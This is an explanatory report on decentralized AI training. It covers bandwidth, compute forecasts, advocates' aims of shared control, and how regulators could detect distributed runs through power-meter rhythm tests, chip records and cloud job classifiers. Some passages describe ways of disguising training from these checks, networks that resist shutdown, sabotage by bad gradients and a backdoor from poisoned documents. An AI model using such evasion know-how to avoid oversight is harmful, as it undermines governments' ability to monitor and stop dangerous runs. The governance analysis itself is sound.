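The links in these examples differ greatly in speed. The table shows how long each would take to send one gradient for a model the size of DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters at 16 bits each), ignoring signal delay.

| Link | Bandwidth | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 60 Mbps | 2 days |
| Business internet connection | 10 Gbps | 18 minutes |
| Core Automation's link | 25 Gbps | 7 minutes |
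| DriveNets' link between two clusters | 111.2 Tbps | 0.1 seconds |
| Microsoft's network | Up to 400 Tbps | 0.03 seconds |
| Epoch AI's design | 6,000 Tbps | 0.002 seconds |

A company with dedicated fiber can use ordinary training methods and avoid the loss of quality seen in volunteer networks, but it needs large sites to justify the investment. The smallest data center in Epoch AI's design draws about 300 megawatts and holds about 110,000 GPUs. It uses 12 times as much power as the Amazon cluster that Sastry and colleagues used to show how conspicuous such buildings are.

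Transformer's article argues that governments could track such companies through their chip purchases, even if the chips went to many sites. Cloud providers also record their customers' network traffic. The article's claim that the fiber between sites is easy to track is weaker, because Microsoft built part of its network from cables it had acquired years earlier, which presumably took little new digging. Someone who found both Fairwater sites from their power consumption would still not know whether the sites were training one model or two.

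## Could decentralized training reach frontier scale?

A company that runs short of power at one site can build a second and connect the two with fiber. Independent contributors would have to match the company's training runs using machines they own or rent, connected over the ordinary internet. They would need enough machines and low-communication methods that still work with thousands of participants. In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that the methods would probably work at that scale, but that decentralized developers were unlikely to amass enough compute for a leading model this decade.

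### Would the methods work with thousands of nodes?

Epoch AI expects engineers to cope with unreliable machines and dishonest participants, so its analysis concentrates on slow connections and the quality that low-communication methods give up. It estimates the lost quality from the scaling study by Charles and colleagues, in which going from one replica to eight had about the same effect as using 1.5 times less compute. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty for M replicas is

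penalty = 1.5^(log₈ M)

For 10,000 replicas, the exponent is about 4.4 and the penalty is about 6, so a network of that size would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model.

This goes far beyond anything researchers have tested. Charles and colleagues tested at most eight replicas, and 10,000 is 1,250 times as many. The DiLoCo test with 64 replicas used a very small model. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, because the factor compounds. Training with 10,000 replicas would need about 3 times as much compute with the penalty of 1.3 that fits the 2.4-billion-parameter models, but about 9 times as much with the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their models.

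The rule underestimated the penalty in an experiment with 32 replicas and overestimated it in one with 16. Sarfi and colleagues' results for 32 replicas and 50 inner steps imply a fourfold penalty, twice what the rule predicts. For their larger model with 16 replicas, the penalty was about 20 percent, while the rule predicts 70 percent. The rule may therefore be too pessimistic for large models and too optimistic for long intervals between synchronizations. A leading model trained over the internet would be large and would also synchronize at long intervals.

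On bandwidth, Epoch AI starts from INTELLECT-1, which used 6e22 FLOP, and adds two improvements.

- **Stronger compression.** Sending a quarter of the entries as 4-bit numbers would allow a model eight times as large. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, compute rises by 8 × 8 = 64 times.
- **Overlap.** INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing, a wait that Streaming DiLoCo could mostly hide. A model n times as large takes n times as long to synchronize. Training between synchronizations also gets shorter, by a factor of about n^0.7, because the network needs far more chips to finish the larger run on time. The two durations are equal when 38 ÷ n^0.7 = 7 × n, which gives n ≈ 2.7. Epoch AI uses the more cautious figure of 2, or 4 times the compute.

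Together these steps bring the total to 6e22 × 64 × 4, or about 1.5e25 FLOP. The largest runs at the time used roughly 5e26 FLOP, over 30 times as much. With the more realistic 4.4-fold gain from compression, the total falls to about 5e24 FLOP. Larger runs would need heavier compression, which Covenant-72B has since used, or longer intervals between synchronizations. Epoch AI acknowledges that many of the techniques remain untested at scale or in combination and that some will fail.

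Sparse updates would also lose their advantage in a network this large. In Covenant-72B's format, each of 10,000 nodes would have to download 160,000 gigabits per round. A single averaged update in 8-bit numbers would be 576 gigabits, which would take about 19 minutes to download over a 500 Mbps connection.

Splitting the model among machines avoids some of these problems, and the square-cube law makes slow links easier to tolerate as models grow. Avraham and colleagues add that a fixed network delay takes up a smaller share of a longer computation. Their compression also improved from about 51-fold in a 1-billion-parameter model to 100-fold in Pluralis-8B, but they caution that two models don't establish a trend.

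They also acknowledge that averaging can keep only a limited number of copies of a stage consistent, however large the model is. Each middle stage of Pluralis-8B had about 16 nodes. If that were the maximum, a model with 100 layers and one layer per stage could use 1,600 nodes. At the run's average rated speed, these would perform about 6e17 FLOP per second if they never waited, one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for a leading data center. Faster chips would raise that total, but more volunteers would not. Each extra stage also adds a round trip for every batch.

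The argument from size is weaker for mixture-of-experts models, which, according to NVIDIA, leading developers now generally use. DeepSeek v3 activates about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so data-parallel replicas would have to synchronize about 18 times as many parameters as for a dense model that does the same computation per token. Every layer also sends tokens to experts on other chips and collects the results, in both the forward and the backward pass. NVIDIA, which sells hardware for this exchange, argues that the exchange requires tightly connected chips. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* divides the experts among nodes, but its largest model had only 9 billion parameters.

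### Could anyone gather the machines?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models such as Grok 4. The largest active network it found, Covenant AI's, was about 300 times slower than a leading data center, which Epoch estimated at 3e20 FLOP per second. Covenant-72B's own figures imply a lower average speed, which would make the network more than 4,000 times slower.

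Decentralized runs were growing faster, however. Epoch AI found that their training compute had increased 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, compared with 5 times a year for leading models. At those rates the gap would shrink fourfold a year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, or mid-2031. Decentralized runs would therefore catch up shortly after the end of the decade if the trend continued, so the forecast depends on how long such growth could last.

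In principle there are plenty of chips. Epoch AI estimates the world's stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and the largest single site held less than 2 percent of it. But Epoch AI thinks decentralized projects could reach only a fraction of that stock, which it estimates from two earlier networks.

| Pool of machines | Speed (FLOP a second) | Compute in about 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B's average | 7e16 | 6e23 |
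| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4e18 | 2e25 |
| AI data center costing as much as Bitcoin's hardware | About 3e20 | 3e27 |

Epoch AI calls Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, the largest collaborative computing project to date. It estimates that a training run on the project's computers would match the scale of the previous generation of leading models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, if volunteers sustained their peak speed for 100 days. Pluralis describes that peak as temporary and puts it at half of Epoch AI's figure. It also concedes that volunteer computing peaked at about a hundredth of the computing power of the chips Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024.

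Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will assemble when a network pays them. Its mining machines can't do the arithmetic needed to train models, so Epoch AI compares the value of the infrastructure instead. At about $30 million for each unit of mining capacity and 943 units in operation, Bitcoin's infrastructure is worth nearly $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data center. Pluralis compares power use, and on that measure Bitcoin is much larger, averaging 17 gigawatts in 2022. Most of the difference arises because AI hardware costs many times more per watt than mining hardware. An AI network would therefore need about as much investment as Bitcoin has attracted to match a single one-gigawatt data center.

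Neither comparison accounts for the efficiency lost by training across many nodes. After a sixfold reduction for that loss, the Folding@home run would be equivalent to about 3.5e24 FLOP in a single cluster, and the Bitcoin-sized run to about 5e26 FLOP.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could still grow 50 to 5,000 times in compute and that growth at the current rate could last three to six years. These figures are inconsistent, because at the current rate of 20 times a year, 50-fold growth takes about 16 months and 5,000-fold growth takes less than three years. Epoch AI may have mistakenly used four times a year, the rate at which decentralized runs are closing the gap with leading runs, which does give three to six years. At 20 times a year, decentralized runs would reach the upper limit of 3e27 FLOP in late 2028, still well short of the roughly 5e28 that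 leading runs would use if they grew fivefold a year.

### The forecast after one year

Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized run used at most 6e23 FLOP. Twentyfold growth would take the record to about 1.2e25 FLOP by the end of 2026. As of early October, Covenant-72B still appears to hold the record at 4.8e23 FLOP, about one twenty-fifth of that level. Even measured from Consilience, which used about 2.9e23 FLOP, the record has less than doubled. Covenant AI began its run before Epoch AI published the forecast, and no completed run that started afterwards has come close to 1.2e25 FLOP.

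The failure to grow came despite plans for a much larger model. According to TAO Daily, Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves promised on Discord, "We are going to train 1 Trillion." BlockEden.xyz reported that the run was due in the second half of May and called it "a research-grade engineering challenge with a marketing-grade deadline". In August, the rebuilt subnet released a model with 8.6 billion parameters, which Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* acknowledges is "marketed as 10B".

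Instead of pooling machines, each miner on the subnet copied the current best model, trained it alone and submitted the result as a challenger. A validator tested both models on the same text and replaced the current best only if the challenger's loss was lower by a statistically reliable margin. Over 70 days, 203 of 2,163 challengers replaced the current best model. This method avoids almost all communication, but it discards most of the training, and each improvement is limited by what one miner can train.

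Dendrite Holdings reports no token count or hardware, so nobody can calculate the training compute. Reaching 1.2e25 FLOP with a model this small would take about 230 trillion tokens, which is implausible for a 70-day contest. The reported scores are still higher than Covenant-72B's, with 75.3 percent versus 67.1 percent on MMLU. Nobody has independently reproduced them, and the company does not say whether the training data contained test questions. If the scores are accurate, the network improved its models without setting a new record for compute.

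Other recent runs are even smaller. The press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (BrandingBuzz.Agency, 2026) reports that the company Chutes trained an 8-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090 gaming cards for $6,500. At the price per FLOP that Macrocosmos paid for Orion-100B, $6,500 would buy about 1.5e21 FLOP, 1/300 of Covenant-72B's total.

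There may be enough machines for a much larger run. According to BlockEden.xyz, Gensyn claims its network had the equivalent of more than 5,000 H100s when it launched in April. At 30 percent of rated speed, 5,000 H100s would perform about 1.3e25 FLOP in 100 days, enough to meet the forecast. But Gensyn runs a marketplace for separate computing jobs, and renting out many chips is much easier than getting them to train one model together.

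Meanwhile, the largest clusters have grown. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a November 2026 article on a hardware benchmark, says that SpaceX's Colossus 2 now has 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 accelerators, both recent Nvidia chips. A Russian news report from the same month, *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), describes a test in which 12,288 GB300s sustained 1.3e19 FLOP a second while training a model with 2 trillion parameters. Those 12,288 chips alone were almost 200 times as fast as Covenant-72B's network.

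If all of Colossus 2's GB300s worked as efficiently as the chips in Nvidia's test, they would reach about 4.7e20 FLOP a second and perform 4e27 FLOP in 100 days. This is an upper estimate for those chips, because the test was 36 times smaller and efficiency usually falls as clusters grow. No one has reported a run of this size, but the estimate is consistent with leading runs having kept growing fivefold a year. In that case, the gap between leading and decentralized runs has widened from about 1,000-fold to about 5,000-fold. If decentralized runs now resumed their earlier growth, they would catch up in about six years, around the end of 2032.

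One year is too short to establish a trend, because records come in jumps and a single well-funded run could make up much of the shortfall. But the forecast has already been wrong in one respect. Epoch AI expected rapid growth that would still fall short of the frontier, and there has been little growth since.

### Cost, memory and competition from large companies

Advocates think a network could eventually gather more compute than any company. Pluralis argues that contributors could use cheap power from small sources such as landfill gas and would avoid the cost of cooling, which it puts at about 40 percent of a data center's operating expenses. It also argues that price is secondary because users prefer the best model, and that smaller networks could produce useful specialized models while they grow. This reasoning depends on a network gathering more compute than the companies, which none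 has come close to doing. The savings are mostly theoretical so far, since Covenant-72B required data-center servers and Orion-100B ran on rented chips in data centers.

The advocates disagree about which method could reach the frontier. Cruz argues that data parallelism can't reach it, because every participant has to hold the whole model and the benefit of extra nodes fades "beyond a couple dozen". Training a trillion-parameter model with AdamW in 32-bit numbers takes 12 terabytes per replica, more than 60 B200s can hold, even if the model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. At the $50 an hour that Cruz quotes for eight B200s, one replica would cost about $400 an hour. Lower precision would reduce this, but a replica would still cost more than a home computer.

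Pipeline parallelism makes it cheaper to take part in a training run, but so far it has not made training much cheaper. A participant in a run like Orion-100B needs one A100 at $1.25 an hour, and a full replica of 16 costs $20 an hour. Cruz presents the replica as 2.5 times cheaper than a Covenant-72B node, but the A100s are also much slower. Orion-100B performed about 2.3e17 FLOP per dollar. Covenant-72B's average round works out to about 3e17 per dollar for the 17 contributors whose updates were accepted, or 2e17 if those whose updates were rejected are included.

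At Covenant-72B's prices and speeds, 10,000 nodes running for 100 days would cost about $1.2 billion and perform roughly 3.5e26 FLOP. After the sixfold penalty, this would be equivalent to a 6e25 FLOP run in a single cluster, about a tenth the size of the largest runs of 2025.

Erdil told Transformer that training a leading model on ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Cruz recalls a prominent researcher saying in an October 2025 debate that distributed pre-training is "like fighting gravity". In Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates that training Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, while training a leading model uses tens to hundreds of thousands. He can imagine decentralized models running on people's own devices while proprietary models dominate in the cloud.

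Improvements in low-communication training are unlikely to close this gap, because large companies can adopt them too and would keep their advantage in chips. Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo, and Epoch AI notes that both DeepMind and Meta have published significant research on the subject. A company can use the same algorithm with a few large sites and fast links, which loses less quality than using thousands of small nodes with slow ones. Epoch AI therefore doubts that leading companies will ever train over the internet. Heim and Pilz think few companies own enough data-center capacity for a leading model, so much of the spare hardware that advocates hope to use probably belongs to the large companies too.

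Developers who want to train a large open model can also use donated computing power, which is easier than building a network. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run that began in September with computing power from a single donor, the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token and is due to train on 18 trillion tokens, which would take about 2.5e24 FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's total.

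The sceptics' case is weakest for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expects much of the compute at the largest scale to go to synthetic data and rollouts. Contributors who only generate rollouts don't add replicas, so the sixfold penalty wouldn't apply to them, and they could supply most of the chips, as they did for INTELLECT-2. But Erdil told Transformer that this kind of training is still poorly understood. Contributors would also have to run the model. A model with 671 billion parameters takes up 671 gigabytes even at 8 bits per parameter, which would fill 28 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each.

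## Why do its advocates want training decentralized?

The startups that train models over the internet are far behind the large companies, and their argument for decentralized training is mostly about who should control AI. Kryś and colleagues summarize the common aim as wider access, open innovation and a counterweight to the dominance of the biggest cloud companies. Pluralis begins its description of itself by quoting Pope Leo XIV, who contrasts people who can train models with people "merely subjected to them". Nous Research, announcing its Hermes 4.3 model, writes about "the playing field for open source AI model developers".

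### Concentration of power

Alexander Long, who founded Pluralis, doubts that free model downloads make up for how few companies can train a leading model. In Pluralis's founding essay, he points out that outsiders can't see or change the data behind Meta's LLaMA models and have no part in making the next one. They depend on a company giving away something that cost it millions of dollars. He doesn't expect falling prices to help either, because kerosene fell from 26 to 5 cents a gallon in Standard Oil's first thirty years and the company still ended up with a monopoly.

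Long also predicted in 2024 that companies would stop giving away weights because they would need to earn back the cost of training. The record since then is mixed. According to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece favoring decentralized training, Alibaba has released three closed models in a row, while Moonshot's open Kimi K3 has beaten leading closed models on key benchmarks.

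Long's alternative is Protocol Learning, in which contributors own the model they train. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, describes a scheme that would work roughly like this:

1. Someone proposes a model, and people who expect it to be useful contribute computing power.
2. The network divides the model among their machines so that nobody ever holds all the weights.
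3. Contributors receive credentials in proportion to their work, possibly with a bonus for joining early, when nobody knows how good the model will be.
4. Anyone who wants to use the model has to spend a credential. The network then issues a new one to the contributors, who can sell it again.

The second step is essential because a participant who could assemble the weights could run the model more cheaply elsewhere and owe the others nothing. Long therefore requires that extracting a usable copy take more computing power than training the model from scratch. Pluralis-8B did not meet this standard, because Pluralis held every stage. The company has continued working on the problem in *Unextractable Protocol Models*.

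A model with hidden weights is hardly open source in the usual sense. Long replies that knowing the training data and method matters more than having the weights, because a company could not then plant hidden behavior in the model. But publishing the data and method doesn't guarantee that every contributor used them. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only about 250 poisoned documents, and outsiders who suspected one in a model with hidden weights couldn't examine the weights.

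Ownership in proportion to computing power also favors whoever has the most of it. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, notes that owners of large clusters could join a network too. By his figures, if Folding@home's volunteers at their peak had trained a model alongside the chips Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024, Meta would own 99.7 percent of the model. Long expects paid networks to become much larger than any company's cluster, which would dilute such a share, but he concedes that bigger contributors would keep more influence.

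### Access without a data center

Gensyn's *GPT@home* quotes researchers from Meta, Google and the startup Together who worry that people with good ideas can't afford to test them at scale. Long makes a similar argument about smaller countries, which could contribute hardware to a shared model instead of paying for a whole one.

Grants can also provide access. About 1,000 researchers from more than 70 countries used a grant of computing power worth roughly €3 million to train BLOOM, an open language model, in 117 days. Long objects that whoever awards the grant decides what researchers may train. In his scheme, designers would have to persuade hardware owners instead of a grant committee, so people without hardware would still depend on those who have it.

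Joining a network has often been expensive as well:

| Run | Hardware needed | Who could join |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Eight B200s, about $50 an hour to rent | Anyone |
| Pluralis-8B | A GPU with 24 GB of memory and a computer with 80 GB of RAM | Anyone, but at most about 60 at a time |
| INTELLECT-2 | Four RTX 3090 gaming cards were enough | Anyone |
| Orion-100B | One A100, about $1.25 an hour to rent | Nobody outside Macrocosmos |

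Taking part in Covenant-72B for a month would cost $36,000 at these prices. Cruz calls the run "permissionless" in its protocol but "emphatically not in the participation sense". A month on a network like Orion-100B would cost only $900 if Macrocosmos admitted outsiders.

Pluralis-8B had a lower hardware requirement, but Avraham and colleagues still refused 99.98 percent of the 3.3 million requests to join, mostly because the run was full. The request count overstates demand, since some clients tried thousands of times.

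### Idle hardware

Gensyn models itself on volunteer computing. More than 5 million people lent their computers to SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. Volunteers' machines also played over ten million games to train the Go program Leela Zero. Both projects consisted of separate tasks that needed almost no communication, so they are better precedents for generating rollouts than for pre-training.

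Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network that used to pay people for computation, is a closer match in hardware. Gensyn says the network once consumed about 70 terawatt-hours a year, or 8 gigawatts on average, spread over several million GPUs. Ethereum shows that payment can bring millions of GPUs into a network, but it provides little evidence about whether those GPUs could train one model together, because Ethereum's miners never had to wait for one another's results.

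Fair Observer argues that home devices are "already paid for" and need no cooling. Their owners still have to pay for electricity, and a network may not keep the devices busy. In the middle stages of Pluralis-8B, where most machines belonged to contributors, the GPUs were busy only 42 to 50 percent of the time. This was partly because Pluralis kept spare capacity there so that the run wouldn't slow down whenever people left.

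Cruz sees more potential in unused data-center capacity. Cloud companies sell it at discounts of up to 90 percent, on the condition that they can take it back at short notice. A training system that keeps running when machines suddenly drop out could use this capacity. Macrocosmos plans to try this, but Orion-100B did not test it.

### Private data

Private conversations, car sensors and security cameras produce far more data than developers have used, and the owners are reluctant to hand it over. Kryś and colleagues think decentralized training may have an advantage here. Each owner could train a copy of the model on their own data and share only the resulting update. Countries could also train a model together without sending their citizens' data abroad. Encouragingly, DiLoCo still works when the copies of the model train on different types of text.

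Most of the startups, however, are not working on training with private data. Long calls that goal "fundamentally different" from his own, and both Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B were trained on public web text.

The two goals also conflict. An owner who trains a full copy of the model can keep it, which defeats Long's plan to sell access. If the network divides the model instead, strangers receive activations computed from the private text and might be able to reconstruct some of it. Private data would also defeat some checks on dishonest contributors, because Covenant AI's test for copied updates and Gensyn's Verde both work only if someone else has the contributor's training data. Training on private data therefore suits a group whose members know one another, such as several hospitals, better than a network that anyone can join.

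### A network without an off switch

Some advocates see resistance to government control as an advantage. Fair Observer argues that a data center "can be outspent, sanctioned, or seized", while a network of millions of devices cannot. Long adds that a few large countries make the rules for models that people use everywhere, though most users had no vote on those rules. His own scheme would give users a say only if they contributed computing power.

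Long also considers this resistance the greatest long-term risk of his proposal, and calls it the No-Off Problem. A company's managers can shut down a model by cutting the power to their servers, but a model spread across a network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its parts. Contributors who own shares in a profitable model would lose income by leaving, and newcomers could replace those who left anyway.

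Long suggests that, in an emergency, outsiders who thought a run was dangerous could join it repeatedly and send bad gradients until training failed. They would lose a lot of money in deposits, but they might succeed if the network checked only a sample of the work. If the network could check all of it with little extra computation, the attack would fail, and Long thinks the only remaining option might be to disrupt the communication lines. Better protection against sabotage therefore also makes a network harder to stop in an emergency.

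Kryś and colleagues share this concern and compare such networks with models whose weights anyone can download. Running a downloaded model for many users still takes specialized chips, usually in large data centers where a government can intervene. A fully peer-to-peer network could train and run a model with no obvious person or company to hold responsible.

They also warn that dangerous capabilities could spread to more people. Post-training, which can unlock stronger abilities in an existing model, works especially well across distant machines. They recommend asking how much risk decentralized models add beyond that of models already available. If decentralized models stay well behind the leading ones and defenses improve, governments may not need to intervene. By that standard, Covenant-72B adds little risk, since its test scores are similar to those of older models that anyone could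 download.

Long expects Protocol Learning to reduce the overall risk, because the training data would be public, control would be shared, and companies would have less reason to race one another. He also expects contributors to block harmful modifications of a model. But contributors would earn more as more people used the model, which would give them a reason to vote against restrictions.

### Who controls today's networks?

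The networks that exist are still easy to shut down. Pluralis could have stopped Pluralis-8B, a run of about 100 machines, by shutting down eight of its own, because only those held the first stage. It could also remove any contributor by refusing to renew the short-lived credential, signed by Pluralis, that each one needed.

Avraham and colleagues write that in their system "no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster", which describes the design they are working toward. Later in the same report, they say that their 2026 run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

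On May 19, the public dashboard of Avraham and colleagues showed Pluralis with 92 percent of the computing power. That share was not typical, because the company had trained alone for the first 5,000 steps and was only beginning to admit others. Its share was later about 56 percent, which would still give it most of the model under Long's rule that ownership is proportional to work.

Other organizers kept control of essential parts too. Prime Intellect ran the trainer for INTELLECT-2, and Covenant-72B depended on a single validator. Closing down one company may not end a network, though. After Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, others rebuilt its pre-training subnet and released a new model by August. Covenant-72B was already finished when Covenant AI left, so nobody has yet seen whether a run would survive losing its organizer halfway through.

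### Tokens and venture money

Kryś and colleagues estimate that the most prominent startups in the field had raised about $145 million in venture capital by mid-2025. Nous Research had raised $50 million, Gensyn $43 million, Prime Intellect $20 million and Pluralis $7.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs nearly $30 billion, so the startups' total would cover about half a percent of one. They can't buy the hardware for a leading model, so they have to persuade other people to contribute it.

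They also have to persuade investors, which encourages large promises. Fortune covered Pluralis's funding round in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI* (Weiss, 2025). Pluralis's founding essay promised a run "exceeding current frontier scale". The company's largest run so far used about 1/16,000 of the compute of the largest runs of 2025. Kryś and colleagues cite Prime Intellect's goal of matching OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. In November of that year, Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3, which it had trained without outside contributors.

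Some networks issue digital currencies, called tokens, which can pay for hardware before the network has any customers. According to Gensyn, Bitcoin and Ethereum paid contributors in their own currencies, gave the largest rewards to those who joined early, and reduced the rewards once the networks were big enough. If a network grows, its tokens may rise in value.

Covenant AI and Macrocosmos both built their systems on Bittensor, where contributors' income depends on the price of TAO, not on whether anyone uses the model. Anyone can download Covenant-72B for free, so its users don't have to pay the contributors. Long wants to solve this problem by hiding the weights. Subnet owners also earn TAO, so an organizer can profit from a widely reported record even if few people use the model.

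Gensyn acknowledges two dangers in paying with tokens. A network may attract much more computing power than anyone wants to use, and it may have trouble with regulators if it is "not sufficiently decentralized". Because of the second danger, a company that issues a token has a legal as well as a commercial reason to call its network decentralized.

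## Could a regulator or treaty inspector detect a run spread over many sites?

A regulator enforcing a compute threshold or a treaty inspector checking compliance has to find the chips and then work out what they are doing, even if the developer discloses nothing.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked which measures would fail first if dangerous models came to need less compute. They expect inspectors to keep control of chips in known facilities, and of new chips from the few factories that make them, but expect finding hidden chips to become impossible as sites shrink.

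### What shows from outside

Cooling equipment makes a large data center recognizable from above. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, yet fits in roughly 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building stands out. Smaller sites look and consume power like many other buildings:

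| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Others with a similar power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or very large chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines and factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to a hospital's or hotel's | Up to 30,000 data centers, plus large hospitals and cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of US businesses |

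The strictest proposed registration rule starts at 16 H100-equivalents. A site of that size would draw about 16 kilowatts, or about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

The evidence for a detection limit near 10 megawatts is thin and comes mainly from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

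Heat images can show that a data center is in use, because its temperature hardly changes over the day. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellites probably can't tell AI data centers from others and may confuse them with industrial buildings. Utility records are an independent check, but a foreign inspector would need the utility's cooperation to see them.

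Network traffic should be more useful for detecting a run when it spans several sites, because some of the data then has to leave the building. How much leaves depends on the training method. Each link in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design would carry 6,000 terabits per second. In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) calculates that a low-communication run of more than 1e25 FLOP could need less than 40 Mbps per site, which an ordinary home connection can carry. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an observer could judge only its volume and route.

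### A power meter at a known site

Once a verifier has found a site, the site's power use can help show whether the chips are training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) develops a test for this. In ordinary training, all the chips compute at high power and then exchange gradients at lower power, about once a second, so the site's total consumption rises and falls rhythmically. Chips that answer users' requests have no common rhythm because the requests start and end at different times.

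The rhythm of a real run drifts when a chip overheats or a link gets congested, and a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues follow the drift with a technique from sonar:

1. They cut five minutes of meter readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measure how strong each frequency is in each piece.
2. A program searches for the path through the pieces that stays on the strongest frequencies while moving only slowly from one to the next.
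3. If the path's score exceeds a limit that sites without a large training run exceed only 1 percent of the time, the test reports training.

On simulated data, the test caught at least 96 percent of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them. Moderate drift did not affect the test, but it cut the detection rate of the better fixed-frequency test from 98 to 23 percent. Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways of disguising a run. The most effective hid 73 percent of the five-minute windows, but a full day of readings was still enough to detect 87 percent of the runs. In a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, training with that disguise also took 93 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

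All the power data came from a model, and Kimpson and colleagues themselves built the part that represents chips serving users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms. The 1 percent false-alarm rate applies only to the simulated facility, and any other equipment with a regular cycle could also trigger the test.

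The test should still work at the larger sites of a low-communication run, since in DiLoCo the chips within a replica synchronize at every step, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. It would work poorly on a home computer, because the rhythm comes mostly from many chips waiting for one another. The rhythm changed the power draw of a single A100 by only about 0.4 percent. A meter also cannot show whether two sites are training the same model, or how large the run is.

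### Chip records and people who talk

Sales records cover chips wherever the buyer puts them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would begin with several years of records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 78 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company. They think further work could identify most of the other owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

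In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) add customs data and bank reports of unusual purchases. They warn that methods a country can use without the other side's permission work less well when compute is spread over several smaller sites. This problem affects purchase records less than satellite images, since splitting a run makes each site smaller but doesn't reduce total spending.

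The people involved may be the best source of information about a run spread over many sites. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whistleblower programs and tracking chips from owner to owner should work even if a developer uses many small clusters. Rahman argues that splitting a run makes it easier to detect, because installing and maintaining hardware in many places takes more staff than a single cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a small site employs few people and leaves few traces. Both can be right, because splitting a run can make each site harder to find while increasing the number of people who know about the run.

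If each person involved has a 1 percent chance of reporting the run in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is about 10 percent with 10 people and 63 percent with 100. A run that involves few people is therefore much less likely to be reported. A government running a secret program can also punish informers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff.

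### What cloud providers could notice

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that programs that classify jobs from cloud providers' records, such as power draw and network traffic, have recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Their accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to mislead them.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to combine the records. They consider developers who run smaller jobs one after another, developers who run them at the same time while exchanging updates, and developers who disguise training as something else. Their method rests on five assumptions:

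- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a leading model.
- These providers record each job's hardware, duration, network use and outside traffic, without looking at the customer's code or data.
- They verify who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a regulator.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months, so the method succeeds if it forces anyone who avoids detection to take three years or more.

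The detection itself has four steps:

1. The provider compares each job's total operations, operations per second and internal bandwidth with fixed limits. A job that exceeds any of them counts as possible training. The limit on total operations is far below the legal threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest 1e24 for a threshold of 1e26.
2. For each customer, the system adds up the flagged jobs that ran one after another.
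3. It also adds up flagged jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then combinations of both kinds.
4. If a total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model in less than three or four years, an inspector takes a closer look.

For example, a customer who ran five jobs of 3e25 FLOP with three providers would keep each job below a threshold of 1e26 FLOP. But each job would exceed the first limit, and the total of 1.5e26 FLOP would prompt an inspection. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job doesn't help much, because extra activity can't lower its operation count, speed or bandwidth.

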